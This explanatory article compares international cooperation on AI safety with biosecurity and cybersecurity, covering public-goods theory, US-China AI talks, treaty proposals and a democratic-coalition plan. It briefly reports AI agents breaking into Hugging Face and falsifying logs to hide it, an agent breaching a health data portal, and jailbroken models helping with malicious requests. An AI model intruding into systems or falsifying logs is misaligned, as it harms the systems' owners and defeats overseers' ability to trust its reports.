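# International cooperation on AI safety compared with biosecurity and cybersecurity

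## What the three fields are and what cooperation means

International cooperation on AI safety is joint or parallel action by states to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. States already cooperate, unevenly, against epidemics, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the debate about AI is largely about whether it calls for the same kind of effort. A virus or malicious code that gets loose in one country can cause damage in another. If dangerous AI systems can also spread harm across borders, a government cannot protect its people through domestic law alone. But a global effort may not be worthwhile if each country that builds such systems can control its own developers.

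### Biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI safety

Biosecurity is protection against harmful organisms and toxins. In its broad sense, it covers natural outbreaks, accidents such as the escape of a virus from a laboratory, and deliberate release by an army or a terrorist group. People who run laboratories often use the word more narrowly, for guarding samples against theft, and use "biosafety" for preventing accidents. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against intrusion, theft and sabotage. AI safety, the youngest and least clearly defined of the three fields, is the work of stopping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through the people who use them or through the systems' own behaviour.

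AI safety overlaps with the two older fields on misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Chinese and American researchers, reports that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. It also reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a similar warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of senior scientists, which met in London in April 2026 and warned that better models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

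Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot readily stop. Some incidents in 2026 came close to this. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, during a safety exercise nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

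States could also come into conflict if one of them misreads an AI incident. For example, an agent being tested by an American company might stray into a Chinese hospital's network and shut it down, and Beijing might mistake the accident for an American operation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the two can look the same to the country affected. Her colleague Kyle Chan gave VOA an accidental attack on a hospital as an example of what the two governments might report to each other. A state can reduce misuse and loss of control at least partly by regulating at home, but it can't control how another government interprets an incident.

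The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, divides the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It has no separate chapter on misread incidents, perhaps because they are as much a diplomatic problem as a technical one.

### Coordination, collaboration and the five steps

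People who disagree about cooperating with China often have different meanings of "cooperation" in mind. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) offers usable definitions, though it notes that scholars have not agreed on any. It uses "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses without undertaking any joint work. Collaboration means pursuing a goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) did when they ran a joint testing exercise. If two governments agree that each will require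 safety tests of its own companies, they are cooperating even if they share no information.

Ranked by how much each asks of a government, the forms of cooperation run in five steps.

1. Sharing information. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.
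2. Warning of incidents. A government tells another about a serious event, possibly an embarrassing one, soon enough for the warning to be of use. The line that carries such warnings is an incident channel.
3. Shared norms. States accept a rule of conduct that does not bind them in law. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
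4. Joint research. States pool people, money or equipment. The International Space Station is the familiar case. A closer one is the Joint Verification Experiment of the late Cold War, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on methods of nuclear verification.
5. Binding limits with checks. States accept a legal ceiling on what they may do and let others verify that they keep to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a comparison of possible institutions, takes the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow as a model, with their intensive monitoring by each side of the other.

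These forms of cooperation are ordered by how demanding they are, but they need not happen in that order. The United States and China agreed on the nuclear norm almost two years before they agreed to set up an incident channel for AI. The Joint Verification Experiment helped bring about later arms control agreements. Still, people who want a binding treaty tend to plan for roughly this sequence. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with secure channels and exchanges of information, then moving to safety commitments and shared research infrastructure, and reaching a formal agreement only in the fourth stage.

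The subject matter can change this ranking. Telling a rival how one tests a model for knowledge of biological weapons is nominally the first step, but it may reveal more than a joint project on a harmless technical standard would.

### Three kinds of shared problem

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that cooperation is "the most rational choice" because no single country can address global challenges alone. The economist Scott Barrett has shown why this conclusion does not follow, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A global public good therefore benefits even countries that contribute nothing, which gives each country a reason to leave the contributing to others. Within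 a country, the state can solve this problem through taxes and compulsion, but no world government exists to do the same between countries. Cooperation may therefore be best for countries as a group even when each would do better individually by not contributing.

How bad the bargain is depends on how individual efforts combine, and Barrett distinguishes three cases. In Barrett (2007), *Why cooperate?*, the labels are single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the same three cases to computer security and pictures them with city walls:

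- If one wall protects the city and the enemy comes over at its lowest point, the laziest builder decides everyone's fate. This is the weakest-link problem.
- If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough. This is the best-single-effort problem.
- If the strength of the wall depends on all the work that went into it, every builder's labour counts, whoever does it. This is the sum-of-efforts problem.

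In Varian's model, player *i* puts in effort *xᵢ*, at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the defence holds. The expected payoff is *P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*, where *P(F)* is the probability that the defence holds, given the combined effort *F*. With two players, *F* is *x₁ + x₂* for the sum of efforts, *min(x₁, x₂)* for the weakest link and *max(x₁, x₂)* for the best single effort. In the sum and best-effort cases, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the other free-rides. In the weakest-link case, neither player gains by making more effort than the other, so the player with the lowest ratio sets the level for both. When Varian adds more players with differing costs, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable and one that depends on its weakest link becomes less reliable.

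Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, since one country that fails to eliminate it undoes the attempt. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class. He expects countries to underspend on prevention and overspend on limiting the damage to themselves, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, because none can rely on the others to stop an attack. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine depended on the best single effort. Researchers in the United States produced it for Americans, and the rest of the world used it. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. Barrett expects most countries to do a little unprompted, while it is cheap, and then to stop well short of what would be best for all, which is a milder prediction than Varian's two-player result.

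If the outcome depends on the best single effort, countries may not need an agreement, provided one rich country wants the outcome badly enough. If it depends on the sum of efforts, they need an agreement that somebody can enforce. If it depends on the weakest link, every country has to take part, and where the laggard is poor rather than unwilling, funding may help more than a treaty.

AI safety has features of more than one of the three categories. A better method of keeping models under control looks like a vaccine, because one laboratory could find and publish it. The release of a dangerous model to the world looks like a weakest-link problem, and how serious that problem is depends on how many countries can produce such a model.

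### Who can build frontier models

In late 2026, the only countries able to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, are the United States and, a short distance behind, China. Bucknall and colleagues call them the two leading AI powers. Computing capacity is a large part of the reason. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy forum AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. He gives no source, so these figures are best treated as rough. He says other countries want a say in the standards but lack the computing power to train rival frontier models.

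A country can run such a model without being able to build one. Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, known as weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. So while two countries can decide what appears at the frontier, far more can misuse models about as capable as the frontier models of a year earlier.

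### What an "alliance" with China would mean

The United States and China are rivals with a limited dialogue on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel. The talks are called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Because one of the two builders is China, proposals for cooperation sometimes come with talk of an "alliance" between Washington and Beijing, but that word normally means a treaty of mutual defence, and no such treaty is in prospect.

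On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet.

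The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and he added that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump called minimal safeguards a positive thing. When asked what they would consist of, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). On the five-step scale, the two governments have promised the first two steps and taken the third in a narrow military form. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

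The United States cooperates more closely with other countries. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the declaration is about protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, and China is not a party.

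### Four positions

People who accept that AI is dangerous still disagree about which countries should act together, and on what. Some support cooperation that includes China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China must deal with each other because both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Others want the United States and its democratic allies to build and govern frontier AI together first, and to seek agreements with adversaries later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves such agreements to the fifth phase of its plan for an allied partnership. A third group wants each country to manage the risks itself, without global rules. Trump expressed this view in Shenzhen when he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"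 (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai. Xi put the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

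## The case for cooperation that includes China

People who want China included mostly don't claim that Beijing is trustworthy. They argue from who could do the damage, in roughly these steps:

1. A serious AI accident or attack would do harm outside the country where it started.
2. Only a few countries can build the systems capable of the worst harm.
3. None of them can prevent that harm alone, because a careless country can still hurt a careful one.
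4. Even rivals would rather the harm did not happen.
5. Therefore the countries that could cause it have to act together.

The argument includes China because China can build frontier models. If only the United States and its allies could build them, the same premises would support an agreement among democracies. The last step of the argument is doubtful because countries can all want something and still leave the work to one another, as Barrett's work on public goods shows. Supporters therefore also have to assume that each country would hold back if it could be sure the others were doing the same.

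### Who has made the argument

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted the argument in outline at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It states that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation".

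The Bletchley Declaration says that many AI risks are international and so are best addressed through international cooperation. That doesn't necessarily follow, since it might be enough for each country to control its own developers. The governments that signed also committed to very little. They resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks and to write "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. A government could sign and keep regulating as it pleased, which probably made it easier for both the United States and China to agree.

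The Bletchley governments also asked for the series of reports that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For that edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed. Their findings help assess how serious the harm could be, but whether rivals should act together is a political judgement that evidence alone can't settle.

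Some scientists have gone further than the governments. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted no AI system to:

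- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help;
- seek undue power or influence;
- give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

In Venice in September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) called AI safety a global public good and urged states to encourage research on independent verification (*Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). By their London meeting in April 2026, their emphasis had shifted towards misuse by criminals and terrorists. They expected that within a year people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. The English text of their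 statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), assigns "a particular responsibility for coordination" to the leading AI countries and names the United States and China. The new emphasis makes the shared interest easier to believe in, because a government that doubts AI could ever escape human control can still fear terrorists with a state's cyber weapons. But the signatories are scientists and can't make commitments for any government.

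On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies joined in with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

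*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text of the employees' letter. The signatories fear that AI systems will soon take over the research that produces their own successors, and that progress will then accelerate beyond human control. They write that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

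The letter does not mention China, but one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, made the connection in a separate comment: "The U.S. and China seem like all you'd need to begin with". A rough count that thezvi quotes puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior people at these companies think, but much weaker evidence of what their other staff think.

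### The limited version

The limited version of the case is for shared red lines, warnings of incidents, and safety research, with each country free to keep building AI. Miailhe, writing in The Korea Times, would build on the talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners, which already cover financial stability and misuse, by adding loss of control, self-improving AI and crisis escalation. The London scientists want the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also want governments to coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to make it harder to buy the materials for a dangerous virus.

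These measures require little trust. If Beijing hid an accident, Washington would know about as little as it would without a warning channel. But no agreement obliges anyone to comply, and developers have probably already crossed the red line on cyberattacks, which applies to any system *able* to carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. Two years after proposing it, the scientists wrote in London that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

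The scientists' proposals are already close to a binding agreement. In Beijing they proposed that governments register the largest training runs, and that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit finds their rules inadequate. In London they asked for testing before release, and for delays where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

### The binding version

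Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and then wrote their own, a conditional treaty. Under it, developers may build powerful models unless inspectors judge a particular model too dangerous. It would work like this:

1. AI safety institutes set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, so the threshold is a first filter for risk. The institutes can revise it, since better algorithms let developers do more with less.
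2. Once a model is over the threshold, public testers examine it at intervals during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and safety procedures. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level.
3. The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
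4. If they find that it does, the governments that joined the treaty must make sure that its development pauses.

Governments would also track sales of AI chips, look for undeclared data centres and require cloud companies to report how much computing power their customers use. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues think it could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

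The proposal is unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Yet the pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. Many models will fall in between, because testing is an immature science. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might stop most frontier development if doubt is enough for a pause, and might hardly ever stop anything if it isn't. The proposal also contains no rule for ending a pause.

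Rivals face a further difficulty because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes recognise one another's results, but the US government would then have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe.

Campaigners for a halt would make prohibition the default. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would allow only an international Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ceiling is a quarter of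 the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers only to report their work.

Under a fixed ceiling, inspectors need only measure computation, not agree on whether a model is dangerous. But the ceiling would also stop harmless models, and rivals would have to hand some of their most valuable research to a joint laboratory. The conditional treaty is less demanding, with no fixed ceiling and no exemption for an international laboratory.

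### The security dilemma

Some supporters add that leaving China out is itself dangerous. They point to the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive step looks like a threat to the other. The other side responds, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict.

Suppose the United States trains a model to find software flaws so that American hospitals can fix them. The same model could find flaws in Chinese hospitals' software, and officials in Beijing can't tell from outside which use the Americans intend, so they fund a rival model as a precaution. American officials take the Chinese project as a sign of hostility and speed up their own, leaving less time for safety tests. The same problem arises in biology, where the London scientists want more research on defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, designed so that it doesn't advance offensive capabilities.

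A security dilemma differs from a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison made in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless there is a penalty for breaking it. In a security dilemma, each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, so incident warnings and shared research can help by reducing mistaken fears. Where racing really is the better choice whatever the other side does, only limits with checks and penalties will work.

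The rivalry between Washington and Beijing probably has elements of both. Amodei signed the July letter, yet Willison quotes him warning that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US". Anyone who holds that view has a reason to stay ahead that a hotline won't remove, even if Chinese models are safe.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that China would cheat. Supporters of a binding agreement reply that it should not depend on trust. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, calls for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Scholefield and colleagues point out that training a large model takes physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors could trace. Another possible reply is that a country that secretly builds a dangerous system might lose control of it and become the first victim.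 But this would deter only a government that takes loss of control seriously, and it is unclear whether China's does. President Xi mentioned the risk in a speech at the World AI Conference, his first known reference to it. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may have meant something broader than AI safety researchers do, including the preservation of human judgement and power.

Another worry is that negotiations would slow the careful side while the other raced ahead. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the letter's signatories, says they want the option of a pause later, supported by an outside party, rather than a pause now. That is a good answer for the letter and for a treaty that holds everyone to the same rules from the start. It helps Miailhe less, because he calls a slowdown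 "a precondition and immediate goal", to allow time to build the means of verification. If the slowdown comes before anyone can check it, the side that keeps its word could lose ground.

Agreement might also come too late. Miailhe answers this concern with the history of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage the layer. Seven weeks later, researchers reported the ozone hole, and within about two years governments had turned the framework into the binding Montreal Protocol. The example shows that early talks can make later action faster, but two years may be too slow for AI. Wolfe says many experts think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, is plausible within that time.

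Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after concrete harm. They would therefore begin with measures that countries can take at home, such as incident reporting and security audits, and use the evidence to build support for a treaty. That would be a sensible hedge, but it wouldn't create the political will for a treaty. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the appeal was unlikely to change much, largely because of opposition from the United States.

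## The case for a coalition of democracies first

Some people who fear both AI accidents and attacks from abroad want democracies to agree on safety rules among themselves first, keep their lead in chips and models, and deal with China from that position. In its strongest form, the argument is that careful development takes time, which a country has only if no rival is about to overtake it. If the United States and China slowed down while roughly level and China cheated, an authoritarian government might soon control the most powerful AI. With a large lead, the United States could discover the cheating late and still recover. Democracies also have less to settle before they begin, since many of them already share intelligence and defence plans.

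Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued similarly for some time. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said "the need for democracies to keep the lead" should be a central theme of the next summit. Amodei, its chief executive, developed the idea into a plan in 2026.

### Who would belong, and what they would share

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei starts from the premise that AI will probably become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to form a global coalition, whose members would:

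- share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny both to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety rules, and have police and intelligence agencies work together against misuse;
- spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by aligning their procedures for approving medicines;
- defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties;
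- coordinate economic support if AI causes job losses that spread across borders.

The coalition's safety rules would be international versions of those Amodei proposes for the United States. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei describes no common regulator. This makes the safety plan coordination rather than collaboration, although cooperation on defence would go much further and amount to an alliance in the ordinary sense.

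The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, which he expects to join readily. Other countries could follow if they met its standards. Ideally the whole world would eventually join, but if it didn't, the democracies would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside.

The coalition's leverage is supposed to come from chips. Denying them to adversaries slows those adversaries down, and offering them to members gives other countries a reason to join. The offer also helps solve the free-riding problem that Barrett describes, because members can refuse to sell chips to a country that contributes nothing. This makes access to chips what economists call a club good, a benefit that a group can withhold from outsiders. A government that would otherwise leave safety testing to others might do its share if its supply of chips depended on it.

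The United States needs allies for this because it doesn't control the whole supply chain. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that China lacks and needs to produce advanced chips at scale. He described chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant factor that the United States can control. He said China has plenty of electricity and engineers and meaningfully lags only in computing power. The plan therefore depends heavily on export controls continuing to work.

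### Three steps towards a slower pace

By September 2026 Amodei had come to believe that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents can behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

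1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
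3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that global pacing will require cooperation with China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he attaches conditions, including a limit on how far the democracies may slow down beforehand. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises this limit as the length of the democracies' lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if the democracies slowed any more. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

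The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the United States would also keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. It would act against smuggling, Chinese use of data centres overseas, the theft of models and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come afterwards. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

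If a dangerous swarm could exist within a year, a lead that takes three to five years to build would come too late to help negotiate limits on it. The narrow agreements address the near-term danger better. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, so governments could presumably seek those agreements immediately.

His November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, changes the emphasis more than the plan. He now names China as the partner in the third step and makes "holding the line on export controls" part of that step. In a footnote, he applauds the White House for agreeing to a hotline with China. The larger change is in domestic policy. He had treated a speed limit as something Washington and Beijing might one day agree on, but he now includes one among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and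 pacing itself. He still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

### Time and bargaining power

A lead is supposed to help in two ways, by giving careful developers time and by giving their governments bargaining power.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that when Chinese models are close behind American ones, companies in both countries feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they led. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American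 models. That model dates from May 2025, but Anthropic reports a similar pattern in more recent Chinese releases.

Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and thinks tighter controls could make it 12 to 24 months by 2028. This roughly matches the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants for work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. But the democracies would have to use nearly all of their lead to get that time. If they were 18 months ahead and slowed down by a year for safety research while China carried on, they would have only six months of lead left to use in bargaining.

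This calculation is a little too pessimistic, because the two countries' progress is not independent. Export controls could slow China during the same period. And if Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic claims, they would have less to copy when American progress slowed.

Even so, two years might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, his fallback is to slow China down to gain time. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment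 is. A coalition might manage alone if alignment needs one or two more years of work, but if it needs ten, the coalition's lead will run out long before the work is finished, and China has to be part of the solution much earlier.

The argument about bargaining power is less clear. Anthropic says that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, and that a commanding lead would give it leverage over China on AI governance. Anthropic doesn't explain in any detail why a government that is behind would accept limits. A limit on how fast the leader can advance would be worth something to a country trying to catch up. But a limit that froze both countries where they stood would leave China permanently behind, and China would have good reason to refuse it.

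The United States would also need something to offer China. The obvious concession is access to chips, which Amodei wants to keep restricting. Without chips, it could offer mostly restraint in its own AI development, which China would value only if the United States were willing to give up part of its lead.

### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has said what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or wider use of AI in its hospitals and schools, and the best model in September might be second best in October. Bauschard wants to know which capability matters, how large the gap is and how long it would last. The Cairo Review's history of American policy, *A Costly Illusion of Control*,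 similarly calls the advantages that China was supposed to gain by building human-level AI first "unspecified".

Anthropic has a partial answer. It ranks competition in model capability above competition in domestic adoption, foreign sales and political stability. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's makers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used the same flaws to break into American systems. Even a few months can therefore matter in cybersecurity, because whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or exploit it.

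The case is weaker for conventional military power, where a one-year lead in models wouldn't by itself make up for China's manufacturing advantage. Amodei fears that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones, but the drones also have to be manufactured. Chhabra himself told senators that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large.

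### Would China still cooperate?

Jordan Ryan objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, he argues that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not just in countries that already trust one another, and that governments will resist rules they had no part in writing. He contrasts the coalition with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, which covered rivals as well as friends.

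Amodei's coalition is open to any country that meets its standards, which makes membership a realistic option for many countries but hardly for China. Members must reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of practising, so Beijing would have to change how it governs before it could join. In practice, the coalition offers China narrow agreements as a non-member.

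Bauschard thinks a large American lead could make even those less likely. It could create a dangerous security dilemma if Beijing thought it had little time left to act. He cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

The proposal's language may also do damage. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after being described as a grave danger, and Beijing did accuse Amodei of fearmongering. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and feels he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Liu is one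 engineer and doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but he describes the American lead as a reason to race, which is the opposite of what the coalition's supporters hope for.

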